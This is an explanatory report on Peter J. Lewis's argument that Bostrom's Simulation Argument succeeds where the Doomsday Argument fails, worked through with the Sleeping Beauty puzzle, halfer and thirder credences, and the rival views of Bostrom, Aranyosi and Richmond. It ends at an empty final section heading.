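# Peter J. Lewis on the Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument

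## The two arguments and the Sleeping Beauty puzzle

In both the Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument, a person reasons probabilistically about their place among all possible observers and reaches an odd conclusion. In the Doomsday Argument, they conclude that humanity will probably end sooner than they had supposed, and in the Simulation Argument, that they are more likely than they had supposed to be living in a computer simulation. Peter J. Lewis (2013), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument*, grants that the two have a similar structure but concludes that the Simulation Argument succeeds and the Doomsday Argument fails.

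Lewis is a philosopher of physics who taught at the University of Miami when he wrote the paper and moved to Dartmouth College in 2017. The metaphysician David Lewis, who also appears in this report, is a different person. Peter Lewis's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a 2007 article, "Quantum Sleeping Beauty", and a research award for work on self-locating belief and the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics. Self-location is the question of who, where or when you are, as distinct from what the world is like. Both arguments depend on how you handle that question.

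### The Doomsday Argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter usually gets credit for the Doomsday Argument, along with the philosopher John Leslie, who championed it, but Carter's role is somewhat unclear. According to *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, Carter published on anthropic reasoning (reasoning that accounts for the fact that observations require an observer) but never on doomsday itself, and Leslie worked from rumours of how Carter made the argument.

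The argument applies Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a credence, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1, when evidence comes in. For two rival hypotheses A and B, the theorem says:

new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A) / (probability of the evidence if B)

The Doomsday Argument compares two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live: S, a small total, on which humanity ends early, and L, a large total, on which it lasts much longer. You already have some credence in each, based on what you know about asteroids, wars and pandemics. The new evidence is your birth rank, your position in the order of all humans ever born, which is roughly 100 billionth.

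Now you treat yourself as a random pick from all the humans who will ever live. This is the step that people fight about. If N humans ever live, a random pick has a 1/N chance of having any given rank from 1 to N. So your actual rank has probability 1/S if the total is small and 1/L if the total is large (assuming that S is big enough to include you), and the theorem gives:

new odds of S against L = old odds × L/S

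Because L is bigger than S, the odds always move towards the small total, by a factor of L/S. Leslie's version uses an urn that you know holds either a few numbered balls or a great many. When you draw a ball with a low number, you become more confident that the urn holds only a few.

The conclusion is that we should be less confident of a long future, and it gives no date for humanity's end. Someone who starts out extremely confident can do the whole calculation and still expect a long future.

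A subtler version of the Doomsday Argument can produce a much smaller shift. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* argues that Carter used Bayes's theorem this way only to compare rival theories, not chance events like heads and tails, and it rebuilds the argument to match. Each theory in this version assigns some chance to a species like ours ending early, and your birth rank shifts your credence among the theories. An early end still becomes more likely than you thought, but never more likely than the highest chance you initially took seriously. If you were certain from the start that the chance was one half, your credence in an early end stays at one half. Most of the literature discusses the simpler version.

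### The Simulation Argument

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) sets out his Simulation Argument. He starts from the assumption, drawn from the philosophy of mind, that a computer would have conscious experiences if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail. He then estimates how much computing power a "posthuman" civilisation, one with most of the technology that physics permits, would need to simulate people like us.

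Bostrom estimates that an ancestor-simulation, his term for a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind, would take very roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second. It could therefore run an ancestor-simulation in one second using no more than about a millionth of its capacity, and a posthuman civilisation might own many such computers.

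How many of the people with experiences like ours would then be simulated? Bostrom's formula is:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

- f_sim is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations.
- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilisations that survive to a posthuman stage.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations (and have the resources to).
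- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that those interested civilisations run.

The derivation is short. Suppose that an average of H people live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. Each ancestor-simulation adds another H people, so for every H unsimulated people there are f_P × f_I × N_I × H simulated ones, and the H cancels out of the fraction. If one civilisation in a thousand becomes posthuman and wants to run simulations, and each of those runs a million, then simulated people outnumber the rest by a thousand to one, and f_sim is about 0.999. Since N_I is probably far larger than a million, f_sim will be close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is close to 0. That leaves three alternatives, at least one of which has to be true:

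1. Almost no civilisations at our level ever reach a posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Cancelling H was a mistake, because civilisations that never run simulations might have far more people than civilisations that do. In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) repaired the argument in two independent ways. The first is to assume that the two average populations don't differ by an astronomically large factor; they show that the argument still works with a factor of a million. The second is to count only people who live at roughly our stage of history.

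So far this is all about civilisations and fractions, and you haven't come into it. To get from the fraction to a credence about yourself, Bostrom adds what he calls a bland indifference principle:

Cr(simulated | f_sim = x) = x

Here Cr is your credence, and the bar means "given that". If you knew that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and had no information about whether you are one of them, your credence that you are simulated should be x. Bostrom compares this with a stretch of junk DNA that has no noticeable effects and is carried by a fraction x of the population. Until somebody sequences your DNA, your credence that you carry it should be x, however much your life and mind differ from other people's. He also argues that if almost everyone lives in a simulation and everyone bets that they do, almost everyone wins.

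The proviso about having no information matters. Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, generalizes the principle from being simulated to any property, and points out that the general rule fails without some restriction. For example, you might know that few people like spaghetti westerns and still be quite sure that you do. Bostrom agrees, but holds that being simulated is different because we have no comparable information about whether we are.

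The Simulation Argument concludes that at least one of three propositions is true. People often describe it as an argument that we are probably living in a simulation, but Thomas (2021), in *Simulation expectation*, says outright that it isn't one. That conclusion needs a further premise, that the first two propositions are probably false, which Bostrom doesn't offer. In his 2003 paper he suggests dividing one's credence roughly evenly among the three, which leaves about one third for being simulated. Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument*, restated the propositions because he thought the philosopher Anthony Brueckner had misconstrued them. Bostrom's own popular writing may have added to the misunderstanding. Bostrom (2003), in *The Simulation Argument*, a newspaper piece, told readers that there is a "significant probability" that they live in a simulation, under a subtitle that called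 the probability "quite high".

### Sleeping Beauty

The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument both involve uncertainty about what the world is like and uncertainty about one's own place in it. Philosophers disagree about how to combine the two even in very simple cases, the standard one being the Sleeping Beauty puzzle.

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday, then put her back to sleep until the experiment is over. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that erases her memory of the Monday waking. Beauty knows the plan in advance, but when she wakes she can't tell what day it is. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes, and what should it be if the researchers then tell her that it's Monday?

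When Beauty wakes, there are three possibilities: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. All three camps below give the two tails possibilities equal credence, because her experience would be the same in either, but they disagree about how much credence to give heads.

**Thirders** say that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 when she wakes and 1/2 when she learns that it's Monday. Adam Elga made this case in 2000. He argued that the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, in which case Beauty, knowing it's Monday, would be thinking about a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Her credence in heads should then be 1/2, so "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" must be equally likely. "Tails and Monday" is also as likely as "tails and Tuesday", so each of the three gets 1/3 when she wakes.

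**Halfers** start from Beauty's credence in heads on Sunday, which is 1/2. She knew then that she would wake up at least once, so David Lewis argued, in reply to Elga, that waking up gives her no new evidence about the coin and her credence should stay at 1/2. The two tails possibilities, Monday and Tuesday, get 1/4 each. When she hears that it's Monday, she rules out "tails and Tuesday". Conditionalisation, the usual rule for updating, scales up the remaining credences in proportion, so her credence in heads becomes 1/2 divided by (1/2 + 1/4), which is 2/3. She is now two-thirds confident that a fair coin lands heads, even if nobody has tossed it yet. David Lewis accepted this result, but thirders think it's absurd.

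**Double-halfers** want to say 1/2 both times. The halfer's sum shows that they can't do this with ordinary conditionalisation, so they have to change something. Mikaël Cozic, for example, proposes a different updating rule called imaging. When Beauty rules out "tails and Tuesday", imaging moves all of its 1/4 to "tails and Monday", the nearest remaining possibility, instead of sharing it between heads and tails. This brings tails back up to 1/2.

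| | Heads and Monday | Tails and Monday | Tails and Tuesday | Credence in heads after "It's Monday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double-halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Thirders sometimes appeal to betting. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she buys a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. She buys one winning ticket if it landed heads and two losing tickets if it landed tails, so she breaks even on average when a ticket costs 1/3. A halfer can reply that this price reflects the number of tickets she has to buy on tails and needn't match her credence.

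### Counting yourself among observers

The same disagreement comes up when the coin toss determines how many people exist. Suppose that one person is created if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, and that you are one of the people created.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist in some class. The coin is fair, so heads gets 1/2. If it landed tails, you are equally likely to be either of the two people, so each of those possibilities gets 1/4. The halfer assigns the same credences. If you then learn that you were the first person created, your credence in heads rises to 2/3. This is a small-scale version of the Doomsday Argument, in which the odds of the smaller population against the larger rise from 1:1 to 2:1, the ratio of the larger population to the smaller. Bostrom (2001) identifies self-sampling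 as the premise that the Doomsday Argument shares with several other controversial arguments, in areas from cosmology to game theory.

Under the self-indication assumption, your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they contain. Tails has twice as many people as heads, so it gets twice the weight, and your credence in heads is 1/3. If you then learn that you were the first, it goes back up to 1/2. A thirder assigns the same credences in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Several critics, starting with Dennis Dieks in 1992, have used this kind of reasoning against the Doomsday Argument.

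(Beauty is one person who wakes up twice, so to apply self-sampling to her literally you have to sample from moments of experience, not from people. Bostrom has a version of the assumption that does this.)

Self-sampling requires you to choose a reference class, the group of observers among whom you count yourself as a random member, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose, as before, that the coin creates one person on heads or two on tails, but your reference class also includes a trillion bystanders who exist either way. Finding that you are one of the coin's people is now about twice as likely on tails as on heads, so your credence in heads drops to about 1/3, the thirder's answer. Narrowing the class also has an effect. If Beauty, on hearing that it's Monday, counts herself only among wakings at which the researchers have just said so, there is exactly one such waking either way,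 and she stays at 1/2 like a double-halfer. For the Doomsday Argument the usual class is all humans, past and future, but it's not obvious which of our descendants would count as human if they change a great deal. Self-indication mostly avoids the need to choose, because it gives the same answer for any class wide enough to include everyone who might, for all you can tell, be you.

### What the two arguments have in common

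People discuss the Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument together because both reach a startling conclusion by reasoning about where you are in a set of possibilities, without any new discovery about asteroids or computers. Aranyosi (2004) notes in *The doomsday simulation argument* that both also need some kind of indifference principle. The Doomsday Argument's principle is about birth ranks, and the Simulation Argument's, which Aranyosi describes as weaker, is about simulated and unsimulated people.

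You can also compare each argument to Sleeping Beauty, in which Beauty is unsure how the coin landed and what day it is. In the Doomsday Argument, the total number of humans corresponds to the coin, and your birth rank corresponds to the day. In the Simulation Argument, whether civilisations run great numbers of ancestor-simulations corresponds to the coin, and whether you are in one corresponds to the day.

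## Lewis's case that the Simulation Argument succeeds and the Doomsday Argument fails

Lewis objected to the Doomsday Argument before he compared it with the Simulation Argument. In *A note on the Doomsday Argument* (Lewis 2009), which *Analysis* published in 2010, he argues that the argument's defenders have to take some position on self-location, and that the argument fails whether they side with the thirders or the halfers.

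### The dilemma

Lewis argues that if you are a thirder, knowing your birth rank has no effect on your credence in humanity's survival. Someone who didn't know their birth rank should lean towards a large human population, and learning that they came early should return them to their original credence, just as learning that it is Monday returns a thirder Beauty's credence in heads to 1/2. In the abstract of his first draft, from July 2009, Lewis made only the general complaint that the Doomsday Argument ignores the lesson of Sleeping Beauty, but he included the full dilemma in the abstract of the August revision.

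Dennis Dieks had already made the case about thirders. His paper *Reasoning About the Future* (Dieks 2005), published in *Synthese* in 2007 with the subtitle "Doom and Beauty", starts from how we use ordinary forecasts. If astronomers tell you the odds of an asteroid strike in the next hundred years, you can apply those odds to your own future because you know what year it is. If you forgot the date, your credences should change drastically, and learning it again would cancel the change. Dieks concludes that the Doomsday Argument wrongly assumes that our ordinary credences don't already reflect our place in history. He says that this follows without the self-indication assumption.

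Dieks rejects the halfer position and thinks that halfers should accept that doom is imminent. Lewis thinks that even halfers can avoid this conclusion. He concedes that, for a halfer, birth rank may confirm a smaller total population over a larger one, just as "It's Monday" raises a halfer's credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3. But a smaller total is not the same as a shorter future, and he adds that the same evidence may confirm a longer future over a shorter one.

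That sounds paradoxical, but Sleeping Beauty offers a way to reconstruct the point. Beauty can ask whether she will wake again, rather than how many times she wakes in total. She will wake again only if the coin landed tails and today is Monday. A halfer gives that possibility 1/4 on waking and 1/3 after hearing that it's Monday. Hearing this therefore makes her more confident both that the experiment is the short one and that she will wake again. Both can rise because the news rules out "tails and Tuesday", in which the experiment is long but nearly over.

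Other critics have made a similar distinction. The published version, *A note on the doomsday argument* (2010), cites a 2009 paper by Ronald Pisaturo, who objects that the Doomsday Argument's formula takes credences about how long humanity lasts in total, but people put in credences about how long humanity has left.

### The Doomsday Argument in numbers

The following example is not Lewis's. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and you give each possibility a credence of 1/2 before you consider your birth rank, which is 100 billion.

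As a halfer, you follow the Doomsday Argument as its defenders intend. Your rank is 1,000 times as probable on the small total as on the large one, so the odds in favor of the small total rise from 1:1 to 1,000:1. Your credence in the small total is now 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

If you are a thirder, there are two steps:

1. Before you know your rank, you weight each total by the number of people it contains. The large total has 1,000 times as many, so the odds of small against large go from 1:1 to 1:1,000, and your credence in the small total drops to about 0.001.
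2. Then you take your rank into account, which multiplies the odds by 1,000 in favour of the small total. They are back at 1:1, and your credence is 1/2.

The cancellation doesn't depend on these particular numbers. For any total n that is at least as large as your birth rank:

final weight of n = prior credence in n × n × 1/n = prior credence in n

The n is the extra weight the thirder gives a larger population, and the 1/n is the probability of having your particular rank in it. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* focuses on this objection among the many critics have raised. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* applies it to a birth rank of 60 billion. From that rank you then learn only that the total is at least 60 billion, which rules out some very early ends to humanity but favours no remaining total over any other.

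The halfer's side of the dilemma looks weaker in this example. Once you know that your rank is 100 billion, a total of 200 billion means that 100 billion people are still to come. If you are 99.9% confident of the small total, you are equally confident of the short future, so distinguishing the two concepts does little to help the halfer.

But Lewis's claim about the evidence holds even here. Consider a future of exactly 100 billion more people and one of exactly 199.9 trillion more. If you are a halfer, the shorter future is already 1,001 times as likely as the longer one before you know your rank. You could have the shorter future either by being halfway through the small population or by being near the end of the large one. After you learn your rank, the shorter future is only 1,000 times as likely, so learning your rank has slightly favoured the longer one.

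So the halfer is already pessimistic about the future before learning their rank, because they give the two totals equal credence while imagining that they don't know where they are in history. A halfer could reject that starting point. Perhaps your 50% forecast for humanity already takes the present date into account, as Dieks says forecasts do. Then 1/2 is the credence you should end up with, which requires a credence of 1/1,001 in the small total before you learn your rank. A thirder has the same credence at that stage, so the halfer needs a reason for it other than the thirder's. I don't think the distinction between total and future supplies one by itself, so the dilemma is much more convincing against thirders than against halfers.

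### From the dilemma to the comparison

Lewis turned to the Simulation Argument two years later. In *A note on the Simulation Argument*, a first draft of the 2013 paper, Lewis (2011) calls it a better argument than the Doomsday Argument. By the 2012 draft, he goes further and concludes that the Simulation Argument succeeds and the Doomsday Argument fails. He grants in that draft that the two have "strong structural similarities", along with "some disanalogies". In the final version he drops the word "strong" and calls the disanalogies "significant".

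Lewis grants the familiar similarities between the two arguments. Both start from your place among a set of possibilities and reach a counter-intuitive conclusion. He replaces Bostrom's three-way conclusion to the Simulation Argument with the claim that you are more likely to be living in a simulation than you initially thought. This version is easier to compare with the Doomsday Argument because it is about how your credence should change.

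The account of the disanalogies below is a reconstruction based on the 2010 dilemma and the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. The most important disanalogy is that we know our birth rank but don't know whether we are simulated.

### The Simulation Argument in numbers

Suppose that either nobody ever runs simulations of people like us, or there are 999 simulated people for every unsimulated one. You give each hypothesis a credence of 1/2, and the number of unsimulated people is the same on both. (This example is also an illustration and not Lewis's.) There are three possibilities for you:

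| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| No simulations exist, and you are unsimulated | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Many simulations exist, and you are unsimulated | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Many simulations exist, and you are simulated | 0.4995 | 0.998 |

A halfer keeps the probability of each hypothesis at 1/2 and divides the second hypothesis's 1/2 among the people who exist if it's true, 999 in 1,000 of whom are simulated. A thirder gives the second hypothesis 1,000 times the weight of the first because it contains 1,000 times as many people, so the probability of being simulated is 999/1,001.

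Now suppose you learn that you are unsimulated. The last row drops out and you scale up the other two. A thirder ends up with a credence of 1/2 that many simulations exist, which is where they started. A halfer ends up with about 0.001, and is therefore nearly certain that nobody ever runs simulations. The halfer's inference has the same form as the Doomsday Argument.

In fact the numbers for the two arguments match all the way through. This table gives your credence in whichever hypothesis has more people, which is the large total in one case and the existence of many simulations in the other:

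| | Halfer | Thirder | Is this our situation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday, birth rank unknown | 0.5 | 0.999 | No |
| Doomsday, birth rank known | 0.001 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Simulation, status unknown | 0.5 | 0.999 | Yes |
| Simulation, known to be unsimulated | 0.001 | 0.5 | No |

(A double-halfer has 0.5 in every row.)

When we reason about doomsday, we are like Beauty after the researchers have told her that it's Monday, but when we reason about whether we are simulated, we are like Beauty when she has just woken up. In both cases, a thirder initially shifts towards hypotheses with more people. Our birth rank cancels this shift for doomsday, but nothing cancels it for simulations. So a thirder can reject the Doomsday Argument and accept the Simulation Argument while applying the same rules to both.

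This contrast depends on our having no good evidence that we are unsimulated. Even inconclusive evidence would lower your credence in being simulated, by an amount that depends on your view of self-location. Suppose your experiences are ten times as likely if you are unsimulated as if you are simulated. A halfer's credence in being simulated then falls from about 0.5 to 0.09, but a thirder's falls only from 0.998 to 0.98. For a thirder's credence to fall to about 1/2, the experiences would have to be some 500 times as likely.

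### Other differences between the arguments

The Simulation Argument also requires less agreement about self-location. The Doomsday Argument infers how many people the world contains from a fact about yourself, your birth rank. Halfers and thirders disagree about that kind of inference. Bostrom reasons in the other direction, from the supposition that the world contains many simulations to the probability that you are in one. In the example, halfers and thirders both put this probability at 0.999, for the same reason that they both treat Monday and Tuesday as equally likely if the coin landed tails.

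You can therefore accept Bostrom's three-way conclusion without taking a side on Sleeping Beauty. Lewis's version also works on either view, at least for someone who thought there might well be many simulations but had assumed they weren't in one. Their credence in being simulated should rise from roughly zero to 0.4995 if they are a halfer, or to 0.998 if they are a thirder.

The Doomsday Argument gives you a credence about the total number of people who will ever live, but you still have to work out whether a small total means a short future. The Simulation Argument also lacks this gap, because the fraction of people who are simulated bears directly on whether you are.

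The Doomsday Argument also has an advantage. In its usual form it counts only ordinary humans, whereas the Simulation Argument counts a simulated person as much as an unsimulated one. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, consider the possibility that a mind should count in proportion to the energy its computation uses. If a simulated person used a millionth of the energy of a human brain, they would count a millionth as much. With only 999 simulated people for each unsimulated one, halfers and thirders would then both have a credence of about 0.0005 in being simulated. Turchin and colleagues point out that large enough numbers can make up for this. With a billion simulations, each a million times as efficient as a brain, you would still most likely be in one. The objection therefore raises the number of simulations the argument needs, but Bostrom's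 estimates of future computing power allow for a lot of them.

### Lewis's own view of Sleeping Beauty

Lewis's verdict fits thirder reasoning well, but his own position is more unusual than the thirder's. Lewis (2010), in *Credence and self-location*, distinguishes uncentred propositions, which are only about what the world is like, from centred ones, which are also about who, where or when you are. He says that Beauty's credence should be 1/2 in the uncentred proposition "The coin landed heads" and 1/3 in the centred proposition "The coin landed heads and it's Monday".

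This is odd, because Beauty knows that if the coin landed heads, she can only be awake on Monday, so you would expect the two credences to be equal. Lewis separates them to keep three principles that the other camps can't all keep. These are conditionalisation; Reflection, roughly the principle that your credence now should match what you expect it to be later; and the Principal Principle, that your credences should match the chances you know about, such as 1/2 for a fair coin. According to Lewis, thirders have to give up or modify conditionalisation and Reflection, and halfers have to give up the Principal Principle.

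Extending this approach to the simulation example gives even stranger results. Your credence that many simulations exist would stay at 1/2, because that proposition is uncentred. But your credence that no simulations exist and you are unsimulated would be about 0.001, and if you spread the rest evenly over the people you might be, your credence in being simulated would be 0.998. You would be almost certain that you were simulated while giving only even odds that any simulations exist. Lewis may have a way to avoid this combination, but a plain thirder doesn't need one, because their credence that many simulations exist also rises.

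Lewis later went further than the modest conclusion of his 2013 paper. In 2023 he and the philosopher Don Fallis gave a talk called "Why we are almost certainly living in a simulation".

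## Philosophers who relate the two arguments differently

A decade before Lewis, Bostrom reached much the same conclusion for different reasons. He defends the Simulation Argument and rejects the Doomsday Argument. In his 2003 paper, he expected readers to suspect that both arguments depend on the same premise.

### Bostrom's weaker premise

Both arguments treat you as a random member of a group, but Bostrom says they differ in what you already know about yourself. In the Doomsday Argument, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who will ever live, even though you know that you live in the early twenty-first century. The Simulation Argument uses his bland indifference principle, which sets your credence in being simulated equal to the fraction of people who are. The principle applies only if you have no information about whether you are simulated.

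Suppose 90% of the cells in a dungeon are blue, and you are in one of them but can't see its colour. Your credence that it's blue should be 90%, which hardly anyone disputes. Now suppose instead that you can see your cell is red but don't know how many cells are blue. Someone who reasons in the doomsday style takes the red as evidence that few are blue, because otherwise a random prisoner would probably be in a blue cell. You can accept the first inference without accepting the second.

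In an email exchange before his 2002 book came out, Bostrom contrasted the two arguments in terms of observer-moments, which are brief stretches of one person's experience. He wrote that the Doomsday Argument needs a reference class containing moments that you could tell apart from your own, and that the Simulation Argument needs only moments that you couldn't. His description of the Simulation Argument is too narrow for the version in his paper. An ancestor-simulation includes ancient Romans, and even a simulated contemporary of yours has different memories from you. The paper's junk DNA comparison is meant to cover such people, whose minds differ from yours.

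The Simulation Argument looks most like the Doomsday Argument when someone objects that we might be early, with all the simulated people still to come. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, agrees that this is possible, but replies that none of these people can tell which generation they are in. If they all guess that they came before the simulations, almost all of them will be wrong. A calendar doesn't help, because a simulated one would show the same year.

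### What Bostrom thinks is wrong with the Doomsday Argument

Bostrom rejects the self-indication assumption, so he can't cancel the doomsday shift as a thirder does. He offers an alternative in "Observation Selection Theory", chapter 10 of his book *Anthropic Bias*.

In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates two people, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. If it lands tails, the machine creates only the person with the black beard. Everyone created knows the setup. They spend an hour in the dark, then an hour with the lights on and a mirror. You see that your beard is black. What should your credence in heads be?

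If each person has one observer-moment per hour and all the moments belong to one reference class, heads produces four moments and tails produces two. Either way, you know that you have a black beard in exactly one of them, so a random moment has a 1/4 chance of being that one on heads and a 1/2 chance on tails. Your credence in heads therefore drops to 1/3. This is a miniature Doomsday Argument, with the black beard in place of an early birth rank.

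Bostrom suggests that people in the dark and people who have seen their beards don't have to use the same reference class. If the moment of knowing that you have a black beard has its own reference class, it was certain to occur however the coin landed, and your credence in heads stays at 1/2.

An obvious objection is that you should move to a credence of 1/3 in heads when the lights come on and you see that your beard is black, since you could work out in the dark that 1/3 would be the right credence if it was. Bostrom replies that you have lost knowledge as well as gained it. You no longer know that "this moment is in the first hour", and "this moment" now refers to a different moment. Conditionalisation covers gaining evidence but not losing it, so it doesn't require you to move to 1/3.

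This reply doesn't show that 1/2 is right, and it's hard to see what losing track of the first hour has to do with how a coin landed. Bostrom claims only that it leaves the choice of reference class open. He prefers the narrower class because the wide one has consequences he finds hard to believe. For example, the first two humans could be nearly certain that they wouldn't have billions of descendants, just because they would be unusually early if they did. Anyone willing to accept such consequences can keep the wide class, and with it the Doomsday Argument. Bostrom therefore calls the argument inconclusive, although he also says in *The Doomsday Argument*, an annotated reading list from the Anthropic Preprint Archive, that he thinks its result isn't valid.

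Bostrom can't make the reference class as narrow as he likes, either. Suppose that on one theory, two of three rooms contain people with black beards and the third contains a person with a white beard, while on another theory, one has a black beard and two have white beards. You have a black beard, which should favour the first theory. If you reason as though you were sampled from all three rooms, your credence in that theory rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But if your class contains only people with exactly your evidence, your credence stays at 1/2, because such a person is certain to exist on both theories. Bostrom has the same worry about cosmology, because in a big enough universe somebody is deluded into making almost any observation. So the class has to include some people whose evidence differs from yours, and he leaves a good deal of freedom about which ones.

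Lewis argues that both halfers and thirders about the Sleeping Beauty problem should reject the Doomsday Argument. This is a stronger conclusion than Bostrom's, which leaves the argument available to anyone who accepts a wide reference class. On simulations, Bostrom's approach gives the same probabilities as the halfer's, not the thirder's.

### Aranyosi's combination of the two arguments

István Aranyosi combines the two arguments and reaches the opposite of what people usually conclude from each. In *The doomsday simulation argument*, he concludes that humanity will almost surely reach a posthuman stage and that we are almost surely not simulated. This is consistent with Bostrom's conclusion that at least one of three options is true. If the first and third are false, the second must be true, so posthumans would exist but almost never run ancestor-simulations.

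This is a reconstruction of how Aranyosi might conclude that universal early doom and our being simulated are both false. Each half of the conclusion is easy to reach if you assume the gloomy result of one of the arguments. If all civilisations like ours die out before the posthuman stage, nobody is around to simulate us. If we are simulated, at least one civilisation reached that stage. But these amount to the same point, that doom and simulation can't both be true, and it doesn't follow that both are false.

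A more promising attempt is to include simulated people in the Doomsday Argument. Suppose you give a credence of 1/3 to each of three futures:

- Humanity ends early, after 200 billion people.
- Humanity becomes posthuman and 200 trillion people live, but nobody runs any simulations.
- The same 200 trillion people live, and they also run a million ancestor-simulations with 200 billion people in each.

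You seem to be the 100 billionth human. If you treat yourself as a random pick from everyone, simulated or not, how strongly this supports a given future depends on the fraction of people in that future who seem to have that rank.

| Future | People who seem to have your rank | Total people | Your credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early end | 1 | 200 billion | 0.5 |
| Posthuman, no simulations | 1 | 200 trillion | 0.0005 |
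| Posthuman, many simulations | 1,000,001 | 200,200 trillion | 0.4995 |

With ancestor-simulations, a long future no longer makes your birth rank surprising, because every simulation contains somebody who seems to have that rank. But in that future you are almost certainly simulated. Aranyosi's combination, a posthuman future in which you are not simulated, gets a credence of only about 0.0005. It remains improbable on the thirder's method, since a thirder gives nearly all their credence to the future with many simulations.

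So the argument also needs a premise that strongly favours a posthuman future without simulations. To end up 99% confident of that future in this example, you would have to start with odds of about 100,000 to 1 in its favour. With those odds you would already believe the conclusion, and the two arguments would only make you less confident of it.

The example also complicates Lewis's comparison, because if you might be simulated, you know only the birth rank you seem to have. His objection to the Doomsday Argument still holds, at least for thirders, because they still find the early end and the simulation-free long future equally likely after taking their apparent rank into account.

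### Richmond's reversed ranking

Alasdair Richmond, a philosopher at Edinburgh, thinks the Doomsday Argument is the better of the two. His case starts from a parody in Timothy Chambers's *Do Doomsday's Proponents Think We Were Born Yesterday?* (2002), which attacks the assumption that being born is enough like having your name drawn from an urn. If it is, Chambers argues, the same reasoning leads to an "Ussherian Corollary" that humanity probably began more recently than we thought. The name refers to Bishop Ussher, who dated the Creation to 4004 BC.

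Suppose 8 billion people are alive now. If 100 billion lived before them, a person picked at random from everyone born so far has about a 7% chance of being alive today. If only 10 billion did, the chance is 44%. Your being alive today therefore favours the short past by a factor of six. Chambers finds this dubious, so he also doubts the urn comparison.

Richmond (2007), in *Doomsday, Bishop Ussher and Simulated Worlds*, defends the Doomsday Argument against the parody. One of his replies is that Chambers should have gone further, because a world that began five minutes ago would make our being alive now even more likely. His main reply is that we have evidence about the past, such as fossils and radiocarbon dates, but no census returns from the future. Doomsday reasoning only multiplies the odds you start with. If your credence in a recent Creation is one in a billion, multiplying it by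 six gives only about six in a billion, whereas an early end to humanity was never that unlikely.

Richmond thinks the parody works better against arguments that lack this kind of evidence. One of his targets is Bradley Monton's version of the Doomsday Argument, which is meant for people who don't know their birth rank. Monton replaced birth rank with another property, such as being alone at a certain address in Kentucky during a certain minute. A random human is 1,000 times as likely to be that person if there are 200 billion humans in total as if there are 200 trillion. But having fewer past humans lowers the total just as having fewer future humans does, so without evidence about birth ranks you could equally well conclude that humanity began recently.

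Richmond's other target is the Simulation Argument. He starts from Tobias Swinden's 1714 argument that Hell is in the Sun, because only the Sun has room for 100 billion or more damned souls. About 6 billion people were living on Earth when Richmond wrote. If you aren't sure which group you are in, your credence that you are in Hell should be 100/106, or about 94%. This can fit your experience if the damned only gradually realise where they are. Richmond objects that if you are in Hell, many of your beliefs about the world are wrong, so it would be arbitrary to go on trusting your beliefs about population sizes.

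He describes the Simulation Argument as "probabilistically similar". The matching worry is that Bostrom's estimates of computing power come from observations that would themselves be simulated if we are. Jonathan Birch later developed this worry into his own objection. The comparison is a bit unfair to Bostrom, who starts from ordinary physics and leaves open the possibility that we aren't simulated, whereas nobody has empirical evidence about the population of Hell.

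In *Why Doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments*, Richmond (2017, first published online in 2016) argues that people who sympathise with doomsday reasoning have particular reason to resist Bostrom's conclusions. He begins with what he calls a "Doomsday lottery" argument, then tries to reach anti-simulation conclusions from weaker assumptions. He says that his arguments use firmer reference classes than Bostrom's, need no indifference principle and take better account of all our evidence.

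The three futures in the table show how a firmer reference class might help, though the calculation isn't Richmond's. Suppose you count only biological humans. Your birth rank is 1,000 times as likely if humanity ends early as in either of the long futures. Your credence in the early end rises from 1/3 to 0.998, and in the future with many simulations it falls to 0.001. Someone who accepts the Doomsday Argument could therefore dismiss simulations on the ground that humanity probably won't last long enough to run them. But counting only biological humans assumes that you are one, and Bostrom's argument is about people who can't tell whether they are biological or simulated.

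Richmond and Lewis disagree most sharply about whether our birth rank is evidence for doom. Richmond thinks evidence about birth ranks is part of what makes the Doomsday Argument respectable, but for Lewis's thirder, even perfect evidence about your rank does not make doom more likely. Richmond considers the Doomsday Argument stronger than the Simulation Argument, though he advises against accepting either one.

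### The view that both arguments share one fate

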